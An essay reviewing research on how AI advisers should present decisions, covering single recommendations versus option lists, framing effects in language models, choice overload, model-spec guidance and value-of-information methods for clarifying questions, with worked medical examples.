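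McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. If people are especially reluctant to overrule one of the recommendations, the algorithm should give that one less often. It can also give no recommendation when it is unsure. They illustrate their model with a simple case in which the person and the algorithm each see one clue. Each clue's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the outcome is bad exactly when the two scores add up to 1 or more. Here, a bad outcome means the patient has the infection. With the point values above, the physician's average loss per patient, compared with always making the right choice, is as follows.

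| What the program shows | Loss if overruling has no personal cost | Loss if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "Treat" if its clue is above 0.5, otherwise "don't treat" | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| "Treat" in the top third, "don't treat" in the bottom third, nothing in between | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Staying silent in the middle third reduces the loss in both columns, and by slightly more when overruling carries a penalty (0.37 points against 0.33). Most of the improvement comes from physicians who know the rule being able to infer from silence that the program's clue is in the middle third. If the physician doesn't know the rule and uses only the other clue, the loss in the bottom right cell rises from 0.70 to 0.98, so a program that withholds advice should tell people why.

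Recommendations can also change people's tastes. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that predicts which films a viewer will like. The service can make its predictions more accurate by learning more about the viewer, or by showing the same kind of film until the viewer comes to like it. Repeated exposure tends to increase liking, and viewers who take the first suggestion that seems good enough will be repeatedly exposed to the kind of film the service recommends.

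A set of options may have the same problem. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people may read a high risk score as a recommendation to act, and a physician who sees "test first: 1.90" above "treat now: 1.25" may feel just as exposed when choosing treatment. If the fear comes from audits, a hospital could also change the audits and keep the recommendation. The sizes of k and m are assumptions, so someone would have to measure them before a designer could say how often a program should give no recommendation. There is some evidence that the effect is real. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright (2023), a study of bail decisions that found recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

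### The case for recommending

The simplest argument for a single recommendation is that the person asked for one. Someone who has spent a week reading about two laptops and asks a chatbot which to buy doesn't need another table of features. A chatbot that withholds an answer puts its designer's view of what would help ahead of the person's own.

The system may also judge the options better than the person does. Villiger expects someone who relies on an AI-powered weather forecast to make better decisions on average about taking an umbrella than someone who looks at the sky. Setting out the options leaves the final choice to the person, who may get it wrong even with good figures. In the study by Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, most of the physicians turned down a treatment when its harms were larger, even though the formula still favoured it. Some of them may have had good reasons that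 the formula left out, but probably not all of them did.

Comparing options takes time and effort too. Villiger argues that it is rational to stop looking for a better option once the likely gain from searching further isn't worth the time and effort. If comparing two nearly tied options, such as testing and waiting in the example, keeps a physician from a sicker patient, quickly recommending either one would be better than a careful comparison.

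Refusing to commit can also shift responsibility onto the person. If someone picks from a list and the choice turns out badly, the company that supplied the list can say that the person made the choice. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contained a sample question about whether to buy a particular company's stock. OpenAI (2025) rejected a reply that only disclaimed expertise and listed factors to consider. It preferred a reply that also declined to give direct financial advice, but still helped the user by saying that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks and offering to make the case for and against the stock.

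The choice of which options to list can steer people without their noticing. In the intensive-care study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians were far more likely to consider diuretics when the screen mentioned them. It is harder to object to a missing option than to a recommendation, which is why OpenAI's 2025 rules against steering users covered "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Adding options doesn't fully solve the problem. Villiger notes that if the new options are worse on average and the good ones aren't listed first, a person who stops at the first acceptable option may end up worse off. Under Miller's proposal, people can at least ask about options of their own.

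### What developers and researchers want from AI advisers

Some researchers want a chatbot to widen the options first and then recommend one if the person still wants a recommendation. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of very rapid AI progress, offers draft text for the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave (*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, 2026). In the draft, the model is an adviser, not a decision-maker. It should point out alternatives, such as intermediate courses and ways to get more information, and question whether someone should make a momentous decision quickly or alone. But the draft also includes the instruction "if they're asking for a recommendation and you have enough context, give it".

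One of Forethought's sample conversations shows the intended order. An executive at OpenAI is about to meet four teams that all want more computing power, and asks how to divide it. Ideally, the model first questions whether a meeting full of lobbying is a good way to make such a large decision, and asks whether the format could change. The executive says there is no time for that and a decision is needed now. The model then leans towards a meaningful increase for the AI alignment team, and discloses that this view rests partly on benefits to society, not only on the company's near-term priorities. When the executive disagrees and wants help presenting a minimal allocation to that team, the model objects briefly and then helps.

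In another sample, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team finds worrying but inconclusive behaviour. The model declines to name the right answer and instead suggests publishing the findings, contacting rivals who may have the same concerns, going to the government, or pausing for 90 days with set conditions for resuming. The question had only two options, and several of those the model adds would also produce information.

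The Forethought draft also tested the scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as the user had framed it, even when they lacked the context to do that well. The draft is based on only a couple of days' work and calls its conclusions very tentative, so this is more an informed suggestion than a finding. It also recognises that constant reframing would annoy people, and proposes reframing only when the user would be grateful for it, now or in hindsight.

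In OpenAI's rules, how directly a model should answer has depended on the kind of question. Under the 2025 version, a model should inform people about legal, medical and financial matters "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", though developers could change that default in their own products. When a user asked whether to break up with a partner, OpenAI wanted the model to ask what had changed and leave the decision to the user, and it marked a plain "yes" as a violation. On a question with no real moral ambiguity, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it wanted a straight answer rather than a survey of opinions.

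OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another value is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively by default. They can take a side or a particular perspective when asked (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but they shouldn't adopt one just because they expect the user to like it.

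The revised Model Spec also covers requests that may differ from what the person would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about somebody who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The model can still recommend an option under this rule, provided that it doesn't act on the recommendation, or quietly remove the alternatives, before the person has chosen.

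OpenAI justifies this restraint on grounds of autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Respecting autonomy doesn't require agreeing with everyone, though. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* combines helping users to "make their own best decisions" with giving them critical feedback.

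Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. A character-based approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement of the person and the situation, whereas a rule might specify the form of advice for each kind of question. Rules are easier to check, but they help only if they settle the difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples give little guidance on hard cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

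### Easy, hard and transformative choices

Whether a system should recommend a single option may depend on the kind of choice a person faces. Villiger distinguishes easy, hard and transformative choices by whether the person could, in principle, rank the options.

In an easy choice, the person can rank all the options by expected value, though it may take some work. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is easy in this sense, and so is choosing between testing and treating once the physician and patient have settled the point values. AI can make the ranking faster and more accurate. Either a recommendation or a ranked list suits such a choice well.

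In a hard choice, no option is better than the others, but they are not equally good either. Villiger, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls such options "on a par". Suppose someone has to choose between becoming a physician, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for one should settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. More information won't settle it either. The person can commit to one career by deciding, for example, to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, and that commitment becomes a reason for the choice.

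A single recommendation would mislead someone facing a hard choice between careers, because it would present one as better when it isn't. The system would be more useful if it described what each career offers and asked questions that help the person work out what to stand for. The person can also adopt a reason from the system's text. Villiger thinks the reason is then their own, as long as they have considered and endorsed it instead of just doing what the system told them. Someone who would rather not commit can let the system pick, which works like tossing a coin.

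In a transformative choice, the person can't know how good an outcome would be for them because they have never experienced anything like it. The standard example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is becoming a parent. Parenthood may also change what the person values, and standard decision theory has no rule for weighing present preferences against future ones.

Villiger argues that an AI system couldn't solve the problem by collecting reports from thousands of parents, because people's scales of value have no common zero or unit. If one parent rates the experience at 80 and another at 40, a third person can't convert either number to their own scale without at least two fixed points, as the freezing and boiling points of water connect Celsius to Fahrenheit. Villiger thinks no such points exist for human values, and concludes that AI can't make a transformative choice rational.

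That conclusion may be stricter than an adviser needs. People have to decide about parenthood anyway, and reports from people in similar circumstances are probably better than nothing. But the conclusion is a good reason for a chatbot to stick to what it can predict, such as the likely costs and medical risks, and not rank the options by how happy they would make the person.

To use this scheme, the system must recognise which kind of choice it is dealing with, and past behaviour is a poor guide. Someone who commits to tennis when tennis and soccer are on a par will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. Villiger suggests that a system could flag a possible hard choice when the options serve different kinds of value, neither is better on every relevant dimension, and the data fit several explanations equally well. The same question can also be hard for one person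 and easy for another. For example, a student who faints at the sight of blood may easily choose philosophy over medicine.

### Combining options with a recommendation

A system can show the options before its recommendation. The physician sees what testing, waiting and treating would each involve, and makes a provisional choice before learning which one the program recommends. This lets the physician weigh their own observations before following the recommendation can become the safe choice. If the physician can still change the decision afterwards, some of the pressure to follow the recommendation in McLaughlin and Spiess's model will return.

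Miller reports on experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that tested three ways of making people think before relying on AI, including making them decide before seeing the recommendation. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly change performance on the task, and participants liked them least of the designs they tried. A less strict version lets the person ask for the recommendation at any point, as Forethought's executive did. This saves time for people who want an answer straight away, but those who most need to think first may be the ones who ask for it immediately.

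A ranked list with reasons puts everything on one screen. For the patient at 25%, a list that gave only the order would put testing first and waiting second without showing that the two are nearly tied. Stating the size of the gaps between options would correct that. Most readers will still see the top item as a recommendation, so a ranked list keeps much of the pressure to conform. It also misrepresents options that are on a par unless it can mark them as such.

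The program could also recommend one option and name the judgement that would change the advice. In the example, testing is best if the burden of the needle and the expense is less than about 0.7 points, and waiting is best if it is more. The program could recommend the test "unless you would much rather avoid a needle". This takes a few seconds to read and leaves the deciding value judgement to the patient. It works when one or two judgements could change the advice, but if six could, the exceptions would be harder to follow than a plain comparison of the options.

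## Building the set of options and stating their costs

A comparison of options helps only if the list includes the good ones and describes their costs in terms the person can use. A system can build such a list in six steps:

1. List what the person could do, including things they could later undo.
2. Add waiting and each way of finding out more as options in their own right.
3. Drop any option that is worse than another in every respect.
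4. State the costs of each remaining option in units the person already uses.
5. Say what would change the ranking.
6. Give the time by which the person needs to choose.

### A finished display for one patient

In the earlier example, the patient has a 25% chance of infection, and late treatment loses 6 of the 20 points. The physician could give a full course of the drug now, do nothing, wait and re-examine the patient at a set time, or gather information by testing before any treatment. The physician could also take blood for the test, start the drug and stop it if the result is negative. This last option was worth 2.65 points, more than any other.

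"Test first, then treat whatever the result" is easy to drop because it puts every patient on the drug, as treating now does, but later and after a needle. Doing nothing is harder to rule out, because it never leads to needless treatment and so isn't worse in every respect. But it beats re-examination only for someone who thinks a needless course does more than 28 points of harm, if treating a real infection does 20 points of good. A system can reasonably leave out an option that only such an unusual judgement would favour, as long as the patient knows they can refuse treatment.

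An option can also be worse than another even when the choice looks like a trade-off. *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes two operations for colon cancer. The simpler one kills 20% of patients. The other kills 16% but adds a 1% risk of each of four serious complications, such as a wound infection. Of every 100 patients, 80 survive without a complication after either operation. The remaining 20 all die after the simpler operation, while after the other, 16 die and 4 live with a complication. The second operation is therefore better for anyone who prefers a complication to death.

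Counts help with the fourth step too, since few patients have any feel for a "point". Suppose the test takes two hours and it is now 2 p.m. The display could then say that about 50 of every 200 patients like this one have the infection and 150 do not, and set out four lines:

| Option | The 50 with the infection | The 150 without it | Best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take blood, start the drug now, stop if the test is negative | 45 treated on time, 5 stopped by mistake | 30 take a full course needlessly, 120 a short one | None of the conditions below applies |
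| Take blood, start the drug only if the test is positive | 45 treated two hours late, 5 missed | 30 take a full course needlessly | A short course would do this patient more than twice the usual harm |
| No test; examine again at 4 p.m. and decide then | 30 treated two hours late, 20 missed | 15 take a full course needlessly | The chance of infection is below about one in six |
| Full course now, no test | 50 treated on time | 150 take a full course needlessly | The chance of infection is above about one in two |

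The last column comes from repeating the calculation with one input changed at a time, and it shows the physician which facts are worth checking. A past bad reaction to this drug matters a great deal, while a small revision of the 25% changes nothing.

The display also needs a deadline, say 2:15 p.m. If late treatment loses 3 points an hour, hesitating for an hour before starting the top option loses 0.68 points on average, while hesitating for a quarter of an hour loses only 0.17. Choosing the second option instead of the first loses 0.75 points, so a long deliberation could easily do more harm than a slightly wrong choice. If nobody has chosen by the deadline, the patient is in effect getting no treatment, an option the designer dropped, so the system should alert someone.

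A language model can write the text for each line. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes a system for sorting job advertisements into occupations. Several explanation programs score how strongly each feature of an advertisement counts for or against each possible occupation. The system turns scores beyond a set threshold into pros and cons, measures how far the programs agree, and uses a language model to present the result in conversation. These pros and cons are reasons to believe or doubt an answer, but they don't include the costs of acting on it. In the patient's case, they would correspond to the signs for and against an infection, and the physician would still need to know what the drug does to someone without an infection.

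### How a system can choose the number of options

Four lines are manageable, but some decisions have dozens of possible acts. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for shortening the list. An AI agent scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then keeps every action that scores within a margin, ε, of the best. Setting ε to 0 leaves only the AI's first choice, while setting it to 1 lets the person choose any action.

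For the patient, the four displayed options would score 1, 0.72, 0.65 and 0.47, and doing nothing would score 0. A margin of 0.3 keeps the first two, and a margin of 0.6 keeps all four. The set shrinks when one option is far ahead and grows when several are close, as it should. But rescaling makes the result depend on the worst option. If someone added an option worth −10 points, a margin of 0.3 would keep all four original options and add doing nothing to the set. A margin in the person's own units, such as one point, avoids this.

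The best ε depends on how well people choose among the remaining actions, so the system has to learn it from its users. The search splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the value in the middle of each half. It discards any interval whose average result is clearly worse than the best, halves the others and tests again, with more trials each time. For this to work, nearby values of ε must give similar results. Straitouri and colleagues ensure this by adding a small random boost to the score of every action except the best, so the sets change gradually as ε grows.

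They tested the system with a forest fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to nearby healthy tiles. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left. The system faded out the burning tiles that the AI had ruled out, and the player picked from the rest. The 1,600 participants played ten games each, with different values of ε.

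At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players using the system did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The improvement over the AI is small but statistically significant, and few decision-support systems have been shown to outperform both people and AI working separately. Most of the gain over unaided play came from the AI, which was already far better than the players.

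Players could not choose a tile outside the set, so the experiment tested restricting people's choices rather than advising them. A physician who knows about an allergy that the program missed has to be able to choose a treatment that isn't on the list. Every action in the game was also of the same kind, with no option to wait or find out more. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. The search may also be hard to copy in a hospital. One run that they illustrate drew 30,000 results from the recorded games, nearly twice as many as people had played, and a hospital can't try out bad values of ε on patients so freely.

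### Whether more options make people put off choosing

A common worry about longer lists of options is that people will put off the choice or leave things as they are. The best-known evidence on physicians comes from Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*. They mailed family physicians a description of a patient with osteoarthritis and asked whether to start a new drug. When one drug was available, 72% prescribed it, but when there were two, only 53% prescribed either, apparently because some found it hard to choose between them. They found similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament. Legislators who had two hospitals to consider closing were more likely to close neither, according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical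 decisions*.

Later studies do not support a general rule. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and found no difference between one drug and two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite of the 1995 result. They randomly assigned 402 US physicians to see either one alternative to the current plan or several. With one alternative, physicians chose it in 44% of decisions. With two or more, they chose an alternative in 62%. (The trial report gives the 1995 figures as 47% and 28%, which appear to be the shares who did not prescribe, with the groups reversed.)

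The effect was largest for a patient with back pain who wanted more of an opioid. When the screen offered one alternative, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, 31% of physicians chose it. With two, three and four such drugs, 55%, 59% and 55% chose one of them. Random picking doesn't explain this well, because it would have raised the share with each added drug, up to 80% with four. The trial used written cases. Its alternatives were all similar drugs, so it doesn't show what happens when the added options are as different as a test and a re-examination.

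Studies of consumer choice are just as mixed. In one experiment, 30% of shoppers who saw six jams on a tasting table bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the number of options had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. People who knew the subject or already had clear preferences did better with more options. The "small" sets in these experiments averaged seven options and the "large" ones 34, so the pooled result doesn't show whether a physician should see two options or four.

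An average near zero can result from harm in some situations and benefit in others. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found that large sets do more harm under four conditions: the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect. Time pressure may also increase the harm. Scheibehenne and colleagues include an experiment with chocolates in which the harm from a larger set was 0.08 without time pressure and 1.21 with it, though only 21 people took part in each version.

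Several of Chernev's conditions apply to a frightened patient choosing among unfamiliar treatments at home, and fewer apply to an experienced physician, unless the department is busy. But a single option isn't necessarily the safe design, even for laypeople. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises appeared more likely to do an exercise than people offered only one, and were more satisfied with their decision.

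When two options are almost equally good, a display can reduce the temptation to choose neither by stating that both are better than leaving things as they are. Redelmeier also suggested that physicians check a choice by naming their second choice and confirming that the first is better.

### Grouping, decoys and defaults

The trial by Altinger and colleagues suggests that a list can also steer people by how it groups options. When three of four lines are anti-inflammatory drugs, physicians may take that as a hint that such a drug is the normal choice. The trial report cites an earlier study by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which physicians became 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the researchers grouped those treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own. For the patient with the possible infection, listing three antibiotics separately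 would make treatment look like the usual course. It is better to give each kind of action one line and let the physician pick the drug afterwards.

An inferior option can also affect a choice even if hardly anyone picks it. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. "Test first, then treat regardless of the result" could be such a decoy, because it makes treating now look better by comparison but doesn't do the same for re-examination. Dropping options that are worse in every respect therefore helps prevent this effect as well as shortening the list. In the related compromise effect, people favour the middle option, so adding an extreme treatment can make an aggressive one look moderate. Researchers have found both effects in choices among products, lotteries, political candidates and policies. *Medical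 rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* extends the research to decisions about which patients should receive scarce care, and reports that people's choices often conflict with their own stated preferences.

Defaults are harder to avoid, because something always happens if nobody chooses. *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* explains that people, including physicians, tend to keep a default partly because it looks like the approved choice and partly because departing from it takes effort and adds personal responsibility. A display with one box already ticked is close to a recommendation, even if the designer didn't intend one. A designer who wants a neutral list should leave every box unticked and state plainly what will happen at the deadline if nobody has chosen.

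The order of the options can also matter, particularly when a language model reads them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between two gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. Conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places. Models trained for mathematical reasoning hardly did, and the 360 people in the study were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. If a chatbot ranks the options before a person sees them, its designer should check that the ranking stays the same when the options are listed in a different order.

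### How gain and loss wording changes a model's advice

People often choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. A treatment that saves 200 of 600 people sounds better than one after which 400 die. Two studies from late 2026 show that language models have the same weakness when they give advice or make a choice.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, somebody is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for both GPT-5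 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Most changes were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". Someone who asked about the startup in terms of failure might get a firm warning, but would hear that it depends if they asked in terms of success. Randomness explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a question in the same wording changed the answer 7% of the time, while rewording it changed the answer 34% of the time.

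Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between a safe option and a gamble. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves no one. Every model chose the safe option less often when the options were described in terms of losses. The researchers also let the models read up to four information cards before choosing, on subjects such as timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

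| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The gap was usually smaller when models had more information, but it did not reliably disappear, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. Part of the reduction may also have come from the content of the cards. Most of them counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

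Reasoning seems to reduce the effect of wording in some tasks. In the study by Ge and colleagues, reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly unaffected by gain and loss wording. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues. One likely explanation is that Ge and colleagues stated how much money was at stake in their gambles, so a model could calculate which was worth more, while Zhang and colleagues didn't state what the startup would pay if it succeeded. A model that has to guess at the benefits and harms is more easily swayed by the wording, which is another reason to state them.

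The simplest safeguard is to ask the same question in both wordings. A designer can ask the model about a patient with "a 25% chance of infection" and, in a separate conversation, about one with "a 75% chance of no infection". Repeating each version a few times shows how much the answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Anyone using a chatbot for a serious decision can do the same by hand. If the answers differ, it is better to ask again with both probabilities in one question than to pick the more welcome answer. When Zhang and colleagues included both probabilities, the share of answers that changed between the two versions fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about as low as for a repeated question. Telling the models to ignore the wording helped less, and answers still changed in 22.8% of cases.

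If the ranking still depends on the wording, the system should show the options without naming a best one. A model that ranks the options the same way under both wordings can still give bad advice.

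## Deciding whether to advise now, ask first or refer the question

Advice can be bad because the adviser lacks a fact that would change it. If a user types only "I have a fever, should I go to hospital?", a chatbot can answer at once, ask a question first, or refer the decision to a qualified person. The physician in the earlier example had a similar choice between treating and testing, but here the user has to supply the information and may give up before the chatbot has enough.

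### When a question is worth asking

An adviser should ask a question when the expected improvement in its advice outweighs the burden on the user. This expected improvement is called the value of information, and the same calculation applies when deciding whether to order a blood test.

Suppose 100 people send the message about a fever, and 10 of them have a serious infection. Going to hospital gains 20 points for each of those 10 and loses 5 for anyone else, so the action threshold is again 20%. At 10%, the best immediate advice is to stay at home. But the chatbot could first ask "Are you breathing faster than usual?" If 7 of the seriously ill people and 9 of the others say yes, sending those 16 to hospital gains 7 × 20 − 9 × 5 = 95 points, or 0.95 per person who sent the message. If reading and answering the question loses each person 0.1 points, the chatbot should ask it.

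Suppose the chatbot can also refer people to a telephone nurse. The nurse sends 90% of the seriously ill callers and 5% of the others to hospital, and each caller loses 1 point for the time and effort of the call.

| What the chatbot does | Average value per person |
|---|---|
| Advises everyone to stay at home | 0 |
| Refers everyone to the nurse | 0.58 |
| Asks about breathing and sends those who say yes to hospital | 0.85 |
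| Asks about breathing and refers those who say yes to the nurse | 0.98 |

The best policy is to ask the question, then use the answer to decide which callers need the nurse. This assumes that the nurse is as accurate with those 16 callers as with anyone else.

A second question may not be worth asking. Of the 84 people who say no, 3 (3.6%) are seriously ill. Suppose the chatbot asks them whether their temperature is above 39°C, and half of the ill people and 30% of the others say yes. A yes raises the chance of serious illness to 5.8%, which is still too low to justify the hospital or the nurse, so the answer would not change the chatbot's advice.

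Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply this rule. The model estimates how likely each possible answer is, simulates the user's replies, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty per question. A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. In one comparison, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, with the same penalty per question. The value-of-information method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

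The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The model had probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

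### How REVOIR chooses between asking and answering

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a fuller method called REVOIR. In their question-answering test, it works as follows before each message:

1. A language model lists up to five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
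2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve each possible meaning. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each meaning in mind, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. REVOIR subtracts the cost of reading and writing the messages. A message is free up to a word limit, and the cost then rises to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit.
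5. REVOIR asks the best question if doing so is worth more than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

REVOIR can also account for users' tendency to correct a wrong answer without being asked. One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose 70 of 100 users mean the first film. All 100 would have to reply if the system asked which film they meant, but only 30 would have to correct it if it answered "Edmund Gwenn". If a correction takes no more effort than a reply, and a wrong first answer does no harm, it is better to answer.

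Naming both actors would make a clarifying question unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 named both when the researchers had it answer directly, while GPT-5.4-mini named only Gwenn and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four productions. A short set of answers can replace a clarifying question, just as option-based advice can replace a guess about what somebody values. This works less well when the question has many possible meanings, or when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo.

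The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user and another grading the answers from 0 to 1. They compared it with several systems, including:

- direct answers, with no questions
- ReAct, in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then asks or answers
- a version of REVOIR that values any reduction in uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not the answer improves
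- a model fine-tuned to ask questions.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's main advantage was asking fewer questions. At its tightest word limit it scored 0.537 with 1.9 questions per conversation, while ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8. Direct answers scored 0.495. The version that only reduced uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct answers. At its loosest word limit, the average fell from 5.6 questions to 2.6, plus 1.3 corrections, and the score rose slightly. ReAct asked more questions, with the average rising from 3.8 to 4.5, plus 0.6 corrections.

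The gains were larger in ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The table shows the results for users whose preferences only the system in the last row had seen before.

| System | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
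| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the user's preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did about as well as constant questioning while asking a tenth as many questions. But this result depended on how it represented the user. When it had no examples and tracked whole sets of preferences instead of estimating each one separately, it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than ReAct.

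When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort in ReAct, it asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve, so more reasoning did not substitute for the calculation. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to refine its answer to its first interpretation of the question.

All the users in these tests were simulated, and real people may be easier to satisfy. Human volunteers reviewed 18 conversations in which the simulated user had rejected an answer, and would have accepted it in 10. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If a drug is dangerous only for people who both have kidney disease and take a certain pill, asking about either one alone may not change the advice, so REVOIR might ask about neither.

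### Separating questions from referrals in medical diagnosis

Tests of medical AI often give a model two choices, to diagnose or to abstain. Abstaining can mean that one more fact would settle the diagnosis, or that a clinician should take over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) separated these two cases by letting models give a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. The study used 50 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset and presented each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence, which made 200 situations. The models were not told how much evidence was missing.

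A model that chose to ask then saw a list of the unanswered questions for that patient and picked one. The reply came from the patient's record, and the model then had to diagnose or defer. The three models' first choices were very different:

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

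At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of the difference may come from their settings, since Yang and Wu turned GPT's reasoning off but left the other two at their defaults. Even when shown all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. There was no more to give, but the requests weren't necessarily unreasonable, because a complete record can still leave a diagnosis in doubt.

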